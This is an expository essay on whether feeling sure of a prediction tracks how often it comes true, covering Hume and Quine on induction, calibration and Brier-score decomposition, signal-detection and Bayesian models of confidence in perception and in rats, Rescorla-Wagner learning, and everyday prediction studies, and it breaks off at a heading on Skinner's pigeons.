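# Does feeling sure of a prediction mean it is likely to come true? Evidence from research on bias and calibration

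## What it means for confidence to match reality

Psychologists use "confidence" to mean how sure a person feels that a judgment or prediction is correct. People express it in words, in bets and sometimes in numbers. For example, a forecaster who gives an 80% chance of rain is reporting fairly high confidence that it will rain. Researchers can collect many judgments, wait for the outcomes, and see how often people were right when they felt sure. This matters because people have to act on someone else's confidence before anyone can check it, as when a patient hears a doctor's firm opinion or a juror hears a witness identify someone with certainty.

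Most confident expectations are so ordinary that we don't notice them. Someone who lights a gas ring expects it to be hot and would be astonished to find it cold. In *Sceptical Solution of these Doubts*, the fifth section of his *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748), the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that such expectations come from custom, or habit. He imagined a highly intelligent person who arrives in the world with no past experience. This person sees one event follow another but has no idea what to expect next. After encountering flame with heat, and snow with cold, many times, the person sees a flame and immediately expects heat. Repetition alone has produced this expectation, since nobody has explained how flame produces heat.

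Hume argued that reasoning is not what leads us from past cases to conclusions about new ones. A person who studies one circle can conclude something about all circles, but nobody who had seen a single billiard ball set another moving, and knew nothing else of collisions, would conclude that every ball behaves this way. We draw that conclusion only after many identical collisions, and Hume thought that if we could not reach it by reasoning from one case, we could not do so from a thousand. His argument is less decisive than he supposed, because a calculated probability can also rise with repetition. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula from probability theory, gives the chance that something will happen again, after it has happened on all of *n* occasions, as (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). That comes to 2/3 after one occasion, 11/12 after ten and 1001/1002 after a thousand. But as Henderson explains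 in *The Problem of Induction*, an entry in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, such calculations need a prior assumption about how likely the various possibilities are, and that may bring back assumptions about the actual world.

Hume held that habit produces a feeling. A person can imagine without contradiction that the second billiard ball stays still when the first strikes it, but this does not feel the way the expected collision feels. People also cannot produce the feeling at will, which is why they can imagine a man's head on a horse's body but cannot choose to believe that such a creature exists. Hume concluded that belief is only a "more vivid, lively, forcible, firm, steady conception" of a thing than imagination alone can reach. He noticed that other things also enliven ideas. A portrait makes an absent friend more present to the mind, and so does coming within a few miles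 of home. Hume counted these cases in favour of his theory, adding that the person with the portrait already believes that the friend exists. But they also raise a difficulty that he did not pursue, because a portrait gives no new evidence about the friend. If conviction is a kind of vividness, and vividness has several sources, then how strongly people feel something may not match how much evidence they have for it.

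An expectation that comes from habit can still be right, as when someone expects a stove ring to be hot. Every feeling of certainty has some psychological cause, including the well-founded ones, so finding the cause does not discredit the feeling. The strength of the feeling does not show that it is right either. The liquid in a thermometer rises for purely physical reasons, yet the thermometer is useful because the liquid stands higher in warm rooms than in cold ones. Confidence is useful in the same way if it is higher for predictions that come true more often.

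### Why there should be any match

Hume thought that habit and nature agree, and called the agreement "a kind of pre-established harmony". He argued that a mental operation so necessary to survival was safer left to instinct than to reason, which is slow, absent in infancy and prone to mistakes. He could not explain how the instinct came to be so well adjusted. In his essay "Natural Kinds" (1969), the American philosopher W. V. Quine used Darwin's theory of natural selection to explain it.

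Quine saw a gap in the idea that repetition explains what people expect. Habits form when *similar* things recur, but any two things are similar in some respect, so something has to pick out the respects that count. Nelson Goodman had made the point with an invented word, "grue". An object is grue if it is green and observed before a certain future date, or blue and not observed before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the same experience supports expecting emeralds first seen after that date to be green and expecting them to be blue. Yet everyone expects green. Quine's explanation was that people are born with a sense of which things resemble each other. The blog post *Evolution Quotes* (2012), from Evolving Thoughts, reprints a passage in which he describes this sense, so far as it fits the regularities of nature, as "presumably an evolutionary product of natural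 selection". He wrote that creatures "inveterately wrong in their inductions" tend to die before they can reproduce.

This gives a reason to expect some match between expectation and outcome, but doesn't establish how close the match is. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper on machine learning, describes Quine's reassurance as pragmatic: we should rely on our inborn sense of similarity because doing so has proved fruitful, even though this doesn't show that other ways of grouping things would fail. Quine expected mature sciences to stop relying on that sense. In *Evolution and Epistemic Justification* (2015), Vlerick and Broadbent argue that natural selection could only test beliefs that mattered to ancestral life, so it lends some support to everyday beliefs, but that support doesn't automatically extend to other beliefs. For example, people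 judge well where a thrown stone will land, but the intuitive physics behind the judgment assumes that objects come to rest of their own accord, which is roughly true where there is friction but wrong as a general law of motion.

When one kind of mistake is more dangerous than its opposite, natural selection can favour a creature that often makes the safer mistake. An animal that bolts at every rustle in the grass is wrong most of the time but may outlive a more accurate neighbour. Vlerick and Broadbent report this in defending evolved thinking, since no creature with limited resources can reduce both kinds of error at once. It also makes feelings a risky guide to probability, because a strong sense of alarm may reflect how bad an event would be more than how likely it is.

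A more general objection applies to Quine's argument and to any attempt to score people's judgments. Hume had raised it one section earlier in the *Enquiry*, arguing that if "the past may be no rule for the future", experience supports no conclusion. A forecaster's success last year bears on this year only if the two years are alike in the relevant ways, and the evidence that years are alike comes from past years. Henderson presents the argument as a dilemma. Pure logic cannot show that nature will stay uniform, because nature could change without contradiction. An argument from experience assumes the uniformity it is supposed to establish. Quine's appeal to evolution has this second problem, because evolutionary biology is itself a product of learning from experience.

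No known argument for trusting track records would persuade a thorough sceptic, and philosophers who defend their use mostly admit this. Even an absurd rule can be justified by its own standard. Someone who always bets against past experience, and has nearly always lost, can use that rule to conclude that the losing is about to stop. The defenders reply that the argument from past success is meant to check whether people who already rely on experience hold consistent beliefs, not to convert someone who rejects it.

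Scoring confidence against outcomes carries some weight as a test because the result can be bad. Vlerick and Broadbent borrow an illustration from the philosopher Peter Lipton. Comparing a thermometer with its own earlier readings could never expose a fault, but comparing it with other thermometers could. Scoring confidence against outcomes is like the comparison with other thermometers, and Vlerick and Broadbent point out that tests of people's own faculties have often shown them to be less reliable than assumed. The sceptic's doubt also applies equally to the hot ring and to a tip for the three o'clock race, so it doesn't help anyone decide which deserves more trust.

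There is still a narrower worry that a particular regularity may be bound to end. Henderson gives the example of a person who has been under forty on every birthday so far. That perfect record is no reason to expect the person to be under forty on the next birthday.

### Calibration, resolution and overconfidence

*Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), a research review for the United States Department of Defense, gives the usual standard for comparing confidence with outcomes. A person is well calibrated if, over the long run, the share of statements that prove true equals the probability the person assigned to them. Of all the things someone calls 80% likely, 80% should happen. The person is overconfident if only 70% do, and underconfident if 95% do. Researchers usually show calibration as a curve. They group judgments by stated confidence, such as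 60% to 69%, work out what share of each group came true, and plot that share against the group's average confidence. Perfect calibration gives a straight diagonal line. Weather forecasters come close to it, but in most of the other tasks in the review, people knew less than they thought they did.

In 2008 the psychologist Don Moore and the economist Paul Healy distinguished three kinds of overconfidence. A student who believes she scored 80 out of 100 on an exam but actually scored 65 has overestimated her performance. If she wrongly believes she beat most of the class, that is overplacement. Overprecision is being too sure that one's estimates are accurate. She shows it if she is 90% sure that her score is between 78 and 82, but the ranges she gives with that much confidence contain the true figure only half the time. The three need not occur together. On a hard test, people tend to overestimate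 their own scores but believe that others did better. A finding of overconfidence is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind the researchers measured.

Calibration has a weakness as a standard, because a person can achieve it while knowing very little. It doesn't measure resolution, also called sensitivity, which is how well confidence separates cases that turn out differently. *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging* (Pournaghdali, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from a test of memory for names and faces. One person thinks that 75% of her answers are right, and 75% are, but she has no idea which ones. Her calibration is perfect and her resolution is poor. Another reports 100% confidence on every correct answer and 60% on every wrong one. His confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, but his 60% ratings are poorly calibrated because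 none of those answers was correct.

"Calibration" is also used more loosely, as in the first of these examples, to mean that a person's average confidence matches their average score. Matching averages can hide errors at particular levels of confidence. Suppose someone is 100% sure of half her answers and 50% sure of the rest, and gets three quarters of each half right. Her average confidence and average score are both 75%, but she is overconfident in the first half and underconfident in the second. From here on, calibration means a match at each stated probability.

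### One score and its parts

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, puts both qualities into one number. Write the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, take the gap between that and the stated probability, square it, and average the squares over all the predictions. Lower is better. A forecaster who says 90% scores 0.01 if it rains and 0.81 if it stays dry. Always saying 50% earns 0.25 whatever the weather does. (Brier's original version also adds in the squared gap for "no rain", which doubles every figure, so published scores are not always comparable.)

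Allan Murphy, another meteorologist, showed in the early 1970s how to take the score apart. Lichtenstein and colleagues give his formula, which in its simplest version amounts to

score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty.

The calculation starts by sorting predictions into groups that share the same stated probability. Miscalibration is the average squared difference between each group's stated probability and the share of the group that came true, with larger groups counting for more. Resolution is the same kind of average, but of the squared difference between the share that came true in each group and the share that came true overall. Uncertainty is the overall share that came true multiplied by the share that did not. It depends only on the events, so it is the same for everyone who predicts them.

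Suppose it rains on 30 days out of 100. Uncertainty is then 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21. Forecaster A says 30% every day. Miscalibration is zero because it rains on 30% of those days. Resolution is also zero because all the days fall into one group, whose rate of rain is the overall average. A therefore scores 0.21.

Forecaster B says 90% on 40 of the days, and it rains on 24 of them. On the other 60 days B says 10%, and it rains on 6. The 10% forecasts are exactly right as a group, but the 90% forecasts are far too high, since it rained only 60% of the time. Miscalibration is therefore 0.4 × (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.036. Resolution is 0.4 × (0.6 − 0.3)² + 0.6 × (0.1 − 0.3)² = 0.06. B's score is 0.036 − 0.06 + 0.21 = 0.186.

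| Forecaster | Miscalibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always 30% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| B: 90% or 10% | 0.036 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.186 |
| B, with 60% in place of 90% | 0 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.15 |

B is overconfident, in the sense of overprecision, but still has the better score because B can tell wetter days from drier ones, which the perfectly calibrated A cannot do. The last row shows that B's overconfidence is easy to correct. Anyone who has seen B's record can read "90%" as "60%", and the miscalibration disappears. This kind of correction would not help A, whose forecasts are already calibrated.

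B is the more informative forecaster, but taking B's forecasts literally, before the correction, can leave someone worse off than following A. For example, a market trader might lose $100 of stock whenever rain catches the stall uncovered. If a cover costs $40 a day to hire, the trader should hire one when the chance of rain is above 40%. Following A means never hiring a cover and losing $3,000 over the hundred days. Following B costs $1,600 in hire and $600 in ruined stock, for a total of $2,200. But if the cover costs $70 a day, a trader who takes B's 90% literally pays $2,800 for hire and loses the same $600 of stock. That total of $3,400 is $400 more than the trader would lose by following A.

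The parts of the score also have limits. Because miscalibration squares the gap, saying 90% where the truth is 60% counts as much as saying 30%, so the figure does not show whether a person is too sure or not sure enough. Murphy's resolution also ignores the direction of errors. A forecaster who announced 0% before every wet day and 100% before every dry one would have the highest possible resolution, 0.21, but the worst possible score, 1. Resolution also depends on the task, not just the person. Pournaghdali and colleagues note that when people do no better than chance, their confidence cannot meaningfully follow their accuracy. A low figure may therefore only mean that the test was too hard.

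### What a record says about a single prediction

All these measures describe collections of judgments. Lichtenstein and colleagues observe that a false statement does not invalidate the judgment that it had a 70% chance of being true, since 30% of such statements should be false. But if someone gives 70% to ten thousand independent statements and only 25 are true, something is wrong with the judgments. The one exception is complete certainty, because a single failure shows that a person who says 100% is not perfectly calibrated.

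Judging whether someone is well calibrated takes more predictions than one might think. If someone makes ten independent predictions at 80% confidence and six come true, they may be overconfident, but a perfectly calibrated person would do that badly or worse about one time in eight. If only sixty out of a hundred come true, bad luck is a very unlikely explanation, since the odds against a perfectly calibrated person doing that badly are well over a hundred thousand to one. Few people make a hundred comparable predictions and write them down, so researchers often pool the answers of many people. The pooled calibration curve may not describe any of them, because the average of an overconfident person and an underconfident one can look excellent.

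Even a long record of perfect calibration does not fully settle how much to trust the next forecast. The philosopher Ian Hacking, whom Henderson cites on a related problem in statistics, distinguished a method that is "usually right" from a conclusion that is "credible on each occasion of use". Calibration establishes the first but not the second, as the two forecasters show. On a day when B would once have said 90%, B has learned from the record to say 60%, while A still says 30%. Both are now perfectly calibrated, yet they give different probabilities of rain for the same afternoon, and neither will be proved wrong whether or not it rains. B's figure is the better guide because B sorts the days more finely, but a third forecaster with better instruments might split B's 60% days further, into some at 90% and some at 30%.

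## Confidence in what we see

Perception is convenient for comparing confidence with outcomes because an experimenter can control the signal, knows the right answer at once and can repeat the test hundreds of times. In 1884 the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce and his student Joseph Jastrow reported one of the earliest such comparisons in *On Small Differences in Sensation*, with themselves as the only subjects. Many psychologists then believed that two sensations had to differ by some minimum amount before anyone could do better than chance at telling which was stronger. Peirce and Jastrow suspected instead that errors came from many small accidents on the way from the skin to the brain, so that even with a tiny difference, people would be right slightly more than half the time.

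They adapted a post-office scale so that its beam pressed steadily on a fingertip. An operator behind a screen either added a small weight and then took it off, or took it off and then put it back, and the subject said which had happened. A shuffled pack of cards decided the order. After each answer the subject rated their confidence from 0 to 3, where 0 meant that "it seemed nonsensical to answer at all" and 3 meant as much confidence as anyone could have about such faint sensations.

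| Confidence mark | Peirce: answers | Peirce: wrong | Jastrow: answers | Jastrow: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 706 | 38% | 1,123 | 30% |
| 1 | 282 | 18% | 594 | 16% |
| 2 | 102 | 10% | 196 | 6% |
| 3 | 35 | 3% | 62 | 3% |

Peirce rated his confidence 0 on most trials, yet 62% of those answers were right. Over 706 trials, guessing would do that well less than once in a billion attempts. Jastrow's results are harder to interpret because in the later sessions he slipped into counting the two kinds of trial and answering accordingly, which may have helped some of his guesses. Still, both men knew more than they felt they knew, and both made errors less often when they were more confident.

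### From evidence to a probability

Signal detection theory, which psychologists adopted from radar engineering in the 1950s, explains how both things can be true. Suppose a cloud of dots drifts either left or right, equally often, and the viewer has to say which. The theory assumes that the brain reduces the display to a single number, which averages μ (a positive value) for rightward motion and −μ for leftward motion. Random noise in the eye and nerves scatters the numbers around these averages in a bell curve whose width (the standard deviation) is σ. The viewer answers "right" whenever the number is above zero.

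If μ and σ are both 1, a rightward display gives a positive number 84% of the time, so the viewer is right on 84% of trials. Psychologists describe how easy the task is by d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the two averages in units of σ, which here is 2. Making the signal fainter brings the averages closer together, but the viewer will still be right more than half the time as long as any gap remains, so there is no threshold, as Peirce and Jastrow had argued.

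The same picture gives a probability of being right on each trial. Say the number comes out at 0.5. Leftward displays sometimes produce that value, but rightward ones produce it 2.7 times as often, as the heights of the two bell curves at that point show. Odds of 2.7 to 1 are a probability of 73%. In general,

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−2μx/σ²)),

where x is the strength of the evidence for the side the viewer has chosen. With μ and σ at 1, x = 0 gives 50%, x = 0.5 gives 73% and x = 2 gives 98%. Someone who reported these figures would be perfectly calibrated. The term 2μx/σ² is the logarithm of the odds of being right, and Peirce and Jastrow had noticed that their average marks rose roughly in line with those log odds.

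Many researchers think that the feeling of confidence is this probability, or the brain's best estimate of it. They call this the Bayesian confidence hypothesis, after Bayes' rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence. It is a strong claim because it requires the viewer to know μ and σ as well as x.

### Signatures in people and rats

Nobody can observe x directly, so researchers test the hypothesis through the patterns it predicts. *Signatures of a statistical computation in the human sense of confidence* (Sanders, Hangya and Kepecs, 2016) simulated an observer who reports the probability of being right, and found two patterns that most people would not expect.

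Confidence in wrong answers falls as the signal gets stronger. When μ is 1, the evidence averages 1.29 behind right answers and 0.53 behind wrong ones. Doubling the signal raises the average for right answers to 2.06 but lowers the average for wrong answers to 0.37, because noise rarely pushes x far onto the wrong side when the signal is strong. An observer who cannot tell strong signals from weak ones must base confidence on x alone, and will be less sure of errors on easy trials than on hard ones.

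The other concerns trials with no signal at all, where the observer can only guess. Noise still produces some value of x, and the observer can't tell that the signal was missing. If the trials range evenly from impossible to very easy, confidence on the impossible ones spreads evenly between 50% and 100%, so it averages 75%. An experimenter who looked only at those trials would diagnose overprecision in someone who was perfectly calibrated across the whole test.

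Sanders and colleagues then looked for these patterns in five people who heard a stream of clicks in each ear and chose the faster one. The rates ranged from 50 clicks a second in each ear to 65 in one and 35 in the other. The listeners rated their confidence from 1 to 5 after each choice, and both patterns appeared over 22,427 trials. When the two rates were equal, the average rating was about 3, the middle of the scale. Among trials of the same difficulty, listeners were more accurate when they gave higher ratings, so they were not simply rating how hard each trial was. The same patterns appeared in another 27 people who judged, without feedback, which of two countries had more inhabitants, and in 28 people who judged moving dots in *Confidence predicts speed-accuracy tradeoff for subsequent decisions*.

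The listeners' ratings were a noisy version of the model's. Sanders and colleagues estimated how closely each person's ratings followed the calculated probability, on a scale from 0 (random) to 1 (exact). The five listeners scored between 0.49 and 0.72. The comparison is also a weak test of calibration, because the researchers converted the model's probabilities into ratings by giving the highest ones a 5 as often as the person had used a 5, and so on down the scale. A good fit therefore means that people ranked their answers in roughly the right order, not that a 5 was nearly always correct. In the country test, only 78.6% of the answers rated 5 were correct.

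The approach grew out of work on rats, which Adam Kepecs and his colleagues had trained to smell a mixture of two odours and indicate the stronger one for a reward. As Medical Xpress reported in *Study shows that laboratory rats calculate confidence to make decisions* (2008), neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, fired more strongly after difficult choices. When the researchers made the rats wait longer for the reward and let them give up and start again, the rats tended to abandon the uncertain trials. In their review *Metacognition in human decision-making* (2012), Yeung and Summerfield point out that even among equally difficult mixtures, the firing differed between right and wrong choices before the rat learned the outcome, so it did not reflect difficulty alone.

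Lak, Costa and colleagues (2014), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required for Optimal Waiting Based on Decision Confidence*, used waiting time as a finer measure of confidence. Ten rats sniffed mixtures of two odors, ranging from 20:80 to 50:50. A correct choice earned a drop of water after a delay of between half a second and eight seconds, but on a small share of trials the water never came, and the researchers timed how long the rat waited. They also calculated how long a rat should wait to collect the most water over a session. This optimal time rises with the log odds of having chosen correctly, so with the delays in this experiment a rat that was 98% sure should wait 4.5 seconds longer than one that was 73% sure. The rats' waiting times fitted this model closely. They waited longer after choices that were more often right, and they gave up sooner after wrong choices on easy mixtures than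 on hard ones.

When Lak and colleagues inactivated the orbitofrontal cortex, the rats chose as accurately as before, but how long they waited became a poorer guide to whether they were right. Judging a smell and acting on confidence in that judgment therefore depend on partly different brain processes. *Behavior and modality general representation of confidence* later recorded from the same region and found single neurons whose activity varied with confidence whether the rat was judging smells or sounds.

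### A probability, or just strong evidence?

These results show that confidence contains information about accuracy, but not that the brain calculates a probability. In *Comparing Bayesian and non-Bayesian accounts of human confidence reports*, Adler and Ma (2018) argue that it is unclear how much the signatures count for or against the Bayesian hypothesis, and that researchers should compare the hypothesis directly with rival models.

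A Bayesian observer does not always show the signatures. Rausch and Zehetleitner (2019), in *The folded X-pattern is not necessarily a statistical signature of decision confidence*, showed that confidence in errors falls with signal strength only if the observer has no reliable evidence about that strength. In the earlier figures, a typical error has x = 0.53 when μ is 1, and the formula gives a confidence of 74%. When μ is 2, a typical error has x = 0.37, but an observer who knows that the signal is strong should give even this small amount of evidence more weight, so confidence rises to 82%.

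Adler and Ma had 11 people sort tilted patterns into two categories at six levels of visibility and rate their confidence. In one task, the categories leaned in opposite directions. In the other, both centred on the horizontal but one spread more widely, so the best dividing line depended on how clearly the person could see. A model that ignored visibility fitted the ratings badly, so people did take visibility into account. They seemed to do this with simple rules rather than by calculating probabilities. Models in which the boundaries between confidence levels shift with visual uncertainty along a straight line or a simple curve fitted better than the Bayesian model, even when the Bayesian model allowed for people being mistaken about how the categories were spread.

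*Challenging the Bayesian confidence hypothesis in perceptual decision-making* (Xue, Shekhar and Rahnev, 2024) tested a simpler alternative, that people rate the strength of the raw evidence without converting it into a probability. The two hypotheses imply different confidence ratings when difficulty changes. With σ at 1, evidence of strength 1 means a 62% chance of being right in a hard task (μ = 0.25), 73% in a medium task and 88% in an easy one. Someone who calculated probabilities would need four times as much evidence in the hard task as in the easy one to give the same rating.

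People hardly adjusted for difficulty. In one experiment, 20 people each made 2,800 judgments of whether a pattern tilted left or right. The amount of evidence they required for a given confidence rating stayed almost constant across difficulty levels, even though the odds of being right with that much evidence changed a great deal. The best raw-evidence model fit the data better than the best Bayesian model for all 20 people. The general pattern held in two further experiments, one that announced the difficulty of each trial and one that kept it constant for 120 trials in a row.

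The conflict with Adler and Ma, who found that people do allow for a poor view, is smaller than it looks. Xue and colleagues measure evidence relative to the noise, so a fixed boundary on their scale already makes some allowance for blur. Together the two studies make the full Bayesian hypothesis hard to defend, at least for ratings of this kind. If people do rate raw evidence, the answers they feel surer of can still be more likely to be right within a task, but "fairly sure" will mean a lower chance of being right on a hard task than on an easy one.

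### How well confidence separates right from wrong

Resolution depends partly on how hard the task is, so comparing people's confidence across tasks requires a measure that allows for difficulty, such as meta-d′. Researchers count how often each confidence rating follows a right answer and how often it follows a wrong one. They then use signal detection theory to calculate the counts expected at any given d′ from an ideal rater, whose confidence uses all the evidence behind the choice. Meta-d′ is the value of d′ at which the expected counts match the actual counts.

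The M-ratio is meta-d′ divided by the person's d′. If someone's choices have a d′ of 2 but their meta-d′ is 1.4, the ratio is 0.7. Their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones only as well as an ideal rater's would on a harder task, with a d′ of 1.4, so they rated their confidence without using some of the evidence that guided their choices. The M-ratio measures resolution, not calibration, so raising every rating by the same amount would preserve their order and, in principle, leave the M-ratio unchanged.

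In practice the separation is imperfect. Pournaghdali and colleagues warn that a general tendency to give high or low ratings can affect meta-d′. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (2025) compared the M-ratio with other measures and found none that was clearly better. The measures that did not correct for task performance all depended on it strongly. Another 2025 paper, *The confidence-noise confidence-boost (CNCB) model of confidence rating data*, argues that it is still unclear how to measure the efficiency of confidence and proposes a new model for doing so.

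The M-ratio can also exceed 1, because confidence can draw on evidence that the brain processes too late to inform the choice. Yeung and Summerfield describe an experiment in which people moved a handle towards one of two targets to report which way dots were drifting. The dots vanished as soon as the hand moved, but the brain was still processing what the eyes had taken in. People sometimes swerved to the other target, more often from wrong to right than the reverse. *Evidence accumulation in the pre-supplementary motor area and insula drives confidence* (2025), a study of brain recordings from patients, found that models in which evidence kept accumulating after the choice fitted better for 13 of 15 people. On average, the models put the confidence judgment 0.3 seconds after the choice, and the confidence of people with longer intervals tended to distinguish right choices from wrong ones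 better.

### When confidence moves and accuracy does not

Jastrow noticed in 1884 that his confidence could diverge from his ability. When he switched to a set of smaller weights, his judgment was improving with practice, but his confidence fell sharply and he never marked it above 1. He and Peirce attributed the drop to memory, since he no longer had the feel of the heaviest weight for comparison.

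Researchers have since found a more systematic distortion, called the positive evidence bias. People take account of the evidence on both sides when they choose, but often give too little weight to the evidence against their choice when they judge how confident they are. For example, one display might produce 3 units of evidence for rightward motion and 1 for leftward, while another produces 6 and 4. The difference is 2 in both cases, so if the noise is also the same, the answer "right" is equally likely to be correct. But a viewer who attends mainly to the evidence for rightward motion will feel surer about the second display.

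*Confidence Is Detection-Like in High-Dimensional Spaces* describes how signal detection theory can account for this. Someone deciding whether anything is there at all should consider the total evidence, whereas someone choosing between left and right should consider only the difference between the evidence for each side. People with the bias rate their confidence in a left-or-right choice partly as though they had been asked whether they saw anything. Rats' confidence can also vary when their accuracy doesn't. In *Contributions of anterior cingulate cortex and basolateral amygdala to decision confidence*, researchers varied the contrast of a striped pattern and the noise around it to create pairs of images that rats judged equally accurately but with different confidence, as measured by how long they waited.

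Such experiments depend on accuracy being equal, which is hard to arrange. *Effects of perceptual and decisional uncertainty on serial dependence in orientation perception* (2025) compared high-contrast and low-contrast patterns with the same ratio of signal to noise. People's average errors in judging the angle were close, at 10.8 and 11.3, but a statistical model suggested that they made more outright guesses at low contrast. This is weak evidence because the model fitted the low-contrast data poorly, but if it is right, some extra confidence at high contrast would be justified. Many studies have found the bias, so poor matching is unlikely to explain all of it. *How disconfirmatory evidence shapes confidence in decision-making* (2025) cites several of them to support the view that people combine evidence less well than they could when judging their confidence, and describes the overall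 correlation between confidence and accuracy as moderate at best.

Even someone who read the evidence perfectly would miss some errors. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, fins at the ends of a line make it look longer or shorter than it is. *Confidence reports during perceptual decision making dissociate from changes in subjective experience* (2025) compared the effect of this illusion with the effect of making one answer correct more often. Both changed whether people called a line long or short. But when people had to reproduce the line's length, the illusion changed what they produced, while the change in frequencies had no clear effect. The illusion seems to alter the evidence itself, the x in the formula, and a calculation that starts from x cannot reveal that x is wrong. A person can therefore look at the line for a long time in good light and become surer of the wrong length.

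## Learning what follows what

Hume traced the expectation that a flame will be hot to custom, but he did not say how much each repetition adds to it. In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a rule that does. They were studying Pavlovian conditioning, in which an animal learns that a signal, such as a light, comes before something that matters to it, such as food. On each trial,

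change in expectation = learning rate × (outcome − expectation).

The part in brackets is the error, the difference between the outcome and what the animal expected. The learning rate is the share of that error the animal corrects in one trial. Suppose the outcome counts as 1 when food comes and 0 when it doesn't, the learning rate is 0.3, and the animal's expectation starts at 0.

| Trial | Outcome | Expectation before | Error | Change | Expectation after |
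|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | food | 0 | 1 | +0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | food | 0.30 | 0.70 | +0.21 | 0.51 |
| 3 | food | 0.51 | 0.49 | +0.15 | 0.66 |
| 4 | food | 0.66 | 0.34 | +0.10 | 0.76 |
| 5 | no food | 0.76 | −0.76 | −0.23 | 0.53 |

The first meal raises the expectation three times as much as the fourth, because by the fourth the food is hardly a surprise. If the next meal is missed, the expectation falls by nearly as much as the third and fourth meals together had raised it. If food follows the light on half of all trials, the rises and falls balance when the expectation is around 0.5, so over time the rule brings expectations roughly into line with frequencies.

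However, the rule does not record how much evidence an expectation is based on. The animal in the table has an expectation of 0.51 after two trials, about the same as an animal that had received food on half of several hundred trials. Someone asked how sure they were should distinguish these two cases, but could not do so from this number alone. Researchers also do not observe the number directly, but infer it from behaviour, such as how much a dog salivates or how often a rat puts its head into the food tray.

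### More than counting coincidences

The rule's more surprising predictions concern several signals presented at once, when the animal compares the outcome with the *sum* of their expectations. Suppose a light already produces an expectation of 0.95 and the experimenter adds a tone. Food still arrives every time, but the error is only 0.05, so the tone gains 0.015 on the first joint trial instead of the 0.30 it would have gained alone. The psychologist Leon Kamin had observed this effect, called blocking, in the late 1960s. Siegel and Allan (1996), in *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model*, credit Kamin with the underlying idea that animals learn about an event only to the extent that it surprises them.

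A signal can even lose strength while food follows it every time. *Contemporary Study of Pavlovian Conditioning* (Rescorla, 2003) describes an experiment in which rats learned that a light and two sounds each led to food. The researchers then presented the light together with one of the sounds, followed by the usual single pellet. The two expectations now added up to nearly 2 but the outcome was still 1, so the error was negative. When the researchers later tested the sounds alone, the rats responded much less to the sound they had heard with the light than to the other one, as predicted from the rule.

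Rescorla nevertheless called the rule oversimplified and "demonstrably incorrect in many ways". For example, it implies that learning about two signals presented together should change by the same amount for each, and some of his own later experiments suggested that it doesn't always. The rule has also lasted because it describes some human errors. Siegel and Allan report a study in which people diagnosed imaginary patients with either a common disease or a rare one. Half the patients with one particular symptom had the common disease and half had the rare one, yet people who saw that symptom diagnosed the rare disease more often. A simple computer network that learned by the Rescorla–Wagner rule made the same mistake. Under the rule, a symptom's weight depends on what the other symptoms do not already predict, which is often useful but is not the same as the probability of the disease.

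### Guessing the total from a part

People can also learn about whole classes of events, such as how long films last, and use that knowledge to make good predictions. In *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006) asked two groups of students (208 and 142) questions that no one can answer with certainty. If a film has taken $10 million so far, how much will it take in all? If a friend quotes line 5 of a poem, how long is the poem? Each student answered one question on each of five topics, and the researchers compared the median answer to each question with the best available guess.

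They worked out that best guess from real records. They assumed that a person is equally likely to come across a film, a poem or a life at any point in its course, and chose the total that was as likely to be too high as too low. The right method depends on the topic. Life spans cluster around an average, which was about 75 years for men in the data, so 75 is a reasonable guess for a man of 18, 39 or 51, and the guess for a man who is already 75 should be a few years higher. Film takings have no such typical value, since most films earn little and a few earn enormous sums. The best guess for a film is about one and a half times its takings so far, or $60 million for a film that has made $40 million. This method would not work for life spans, because it would predict that a ten-year-old girl will live to 15. For the careers of members of the US House of Representatives, the best guess adds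 a fixed number of years to the time already served.

The students' median answers followed the right pattern each time. Griffiths and Tenenbaum could not distinguish them from the best guesses for life spans, film lengths, film takings, poems and congressional careers, and the answers for cake baking times came close. They dropped a question about marriages because 52% of the students answered "forever". The students clearly failed only on the reigns of Egyptian pharaohs. They correctly added a fixed number of years to the time already served, but they added too many. When the researchers asked 35 other students how long a pharaoh typically reigned, the median answer was 30 years. That answer implies adding about twelve years, whereas the historical records imply adding between six and seven. Without much direct experience of pharaohs, the students had apparently reasoned from more familiar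 rulers.

In 2008 the psychologists Michael Mozer, Harold Pashler and Hadjar Homaei replied that the students' median answer could be accurate even if each student knew only a few instances. Suppose each person can recall two or three life spans and answers with the shortest one that exceeds the age in the question. Many individual answers would be poor, but because people remember different cases, the median could still be close to the best guess.

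Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish (2009), in *The Wisdom of Individuals*, tested this by questioning the same people repeatedly and using each answer to generate the next question. For example, if someone predicts that a man will live to 80, that prediction helps determine the age of the next man they hear about. Over many rounds, the starting values should matter less, and the answers should increasingly reflect the person's general beliefs about life spans. The results did not fit the few-instances model, and the researchers concluded that individuals have fairly sophisticated knowledge of everyday quantities.

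Even someone who makes the best possible guess of this kind should have little confidence that the true figure will be close to it. For a film that has made $10 million so far, Griffiths and Tenenbaum's formula gives a best guess of $15 million for the total, but also a 10% chance that the total will pass $38 million and a 10% chance that it will stay below $10.6 million. A well-calibrated person who wanted to be 80% sure would have to give the whole range from $10.6 million to $38 million. The students gave only single numbers, so the experiment shows that they could predict well but not whether they knew how uncertain their predictions were.

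### Skinner's pigeons

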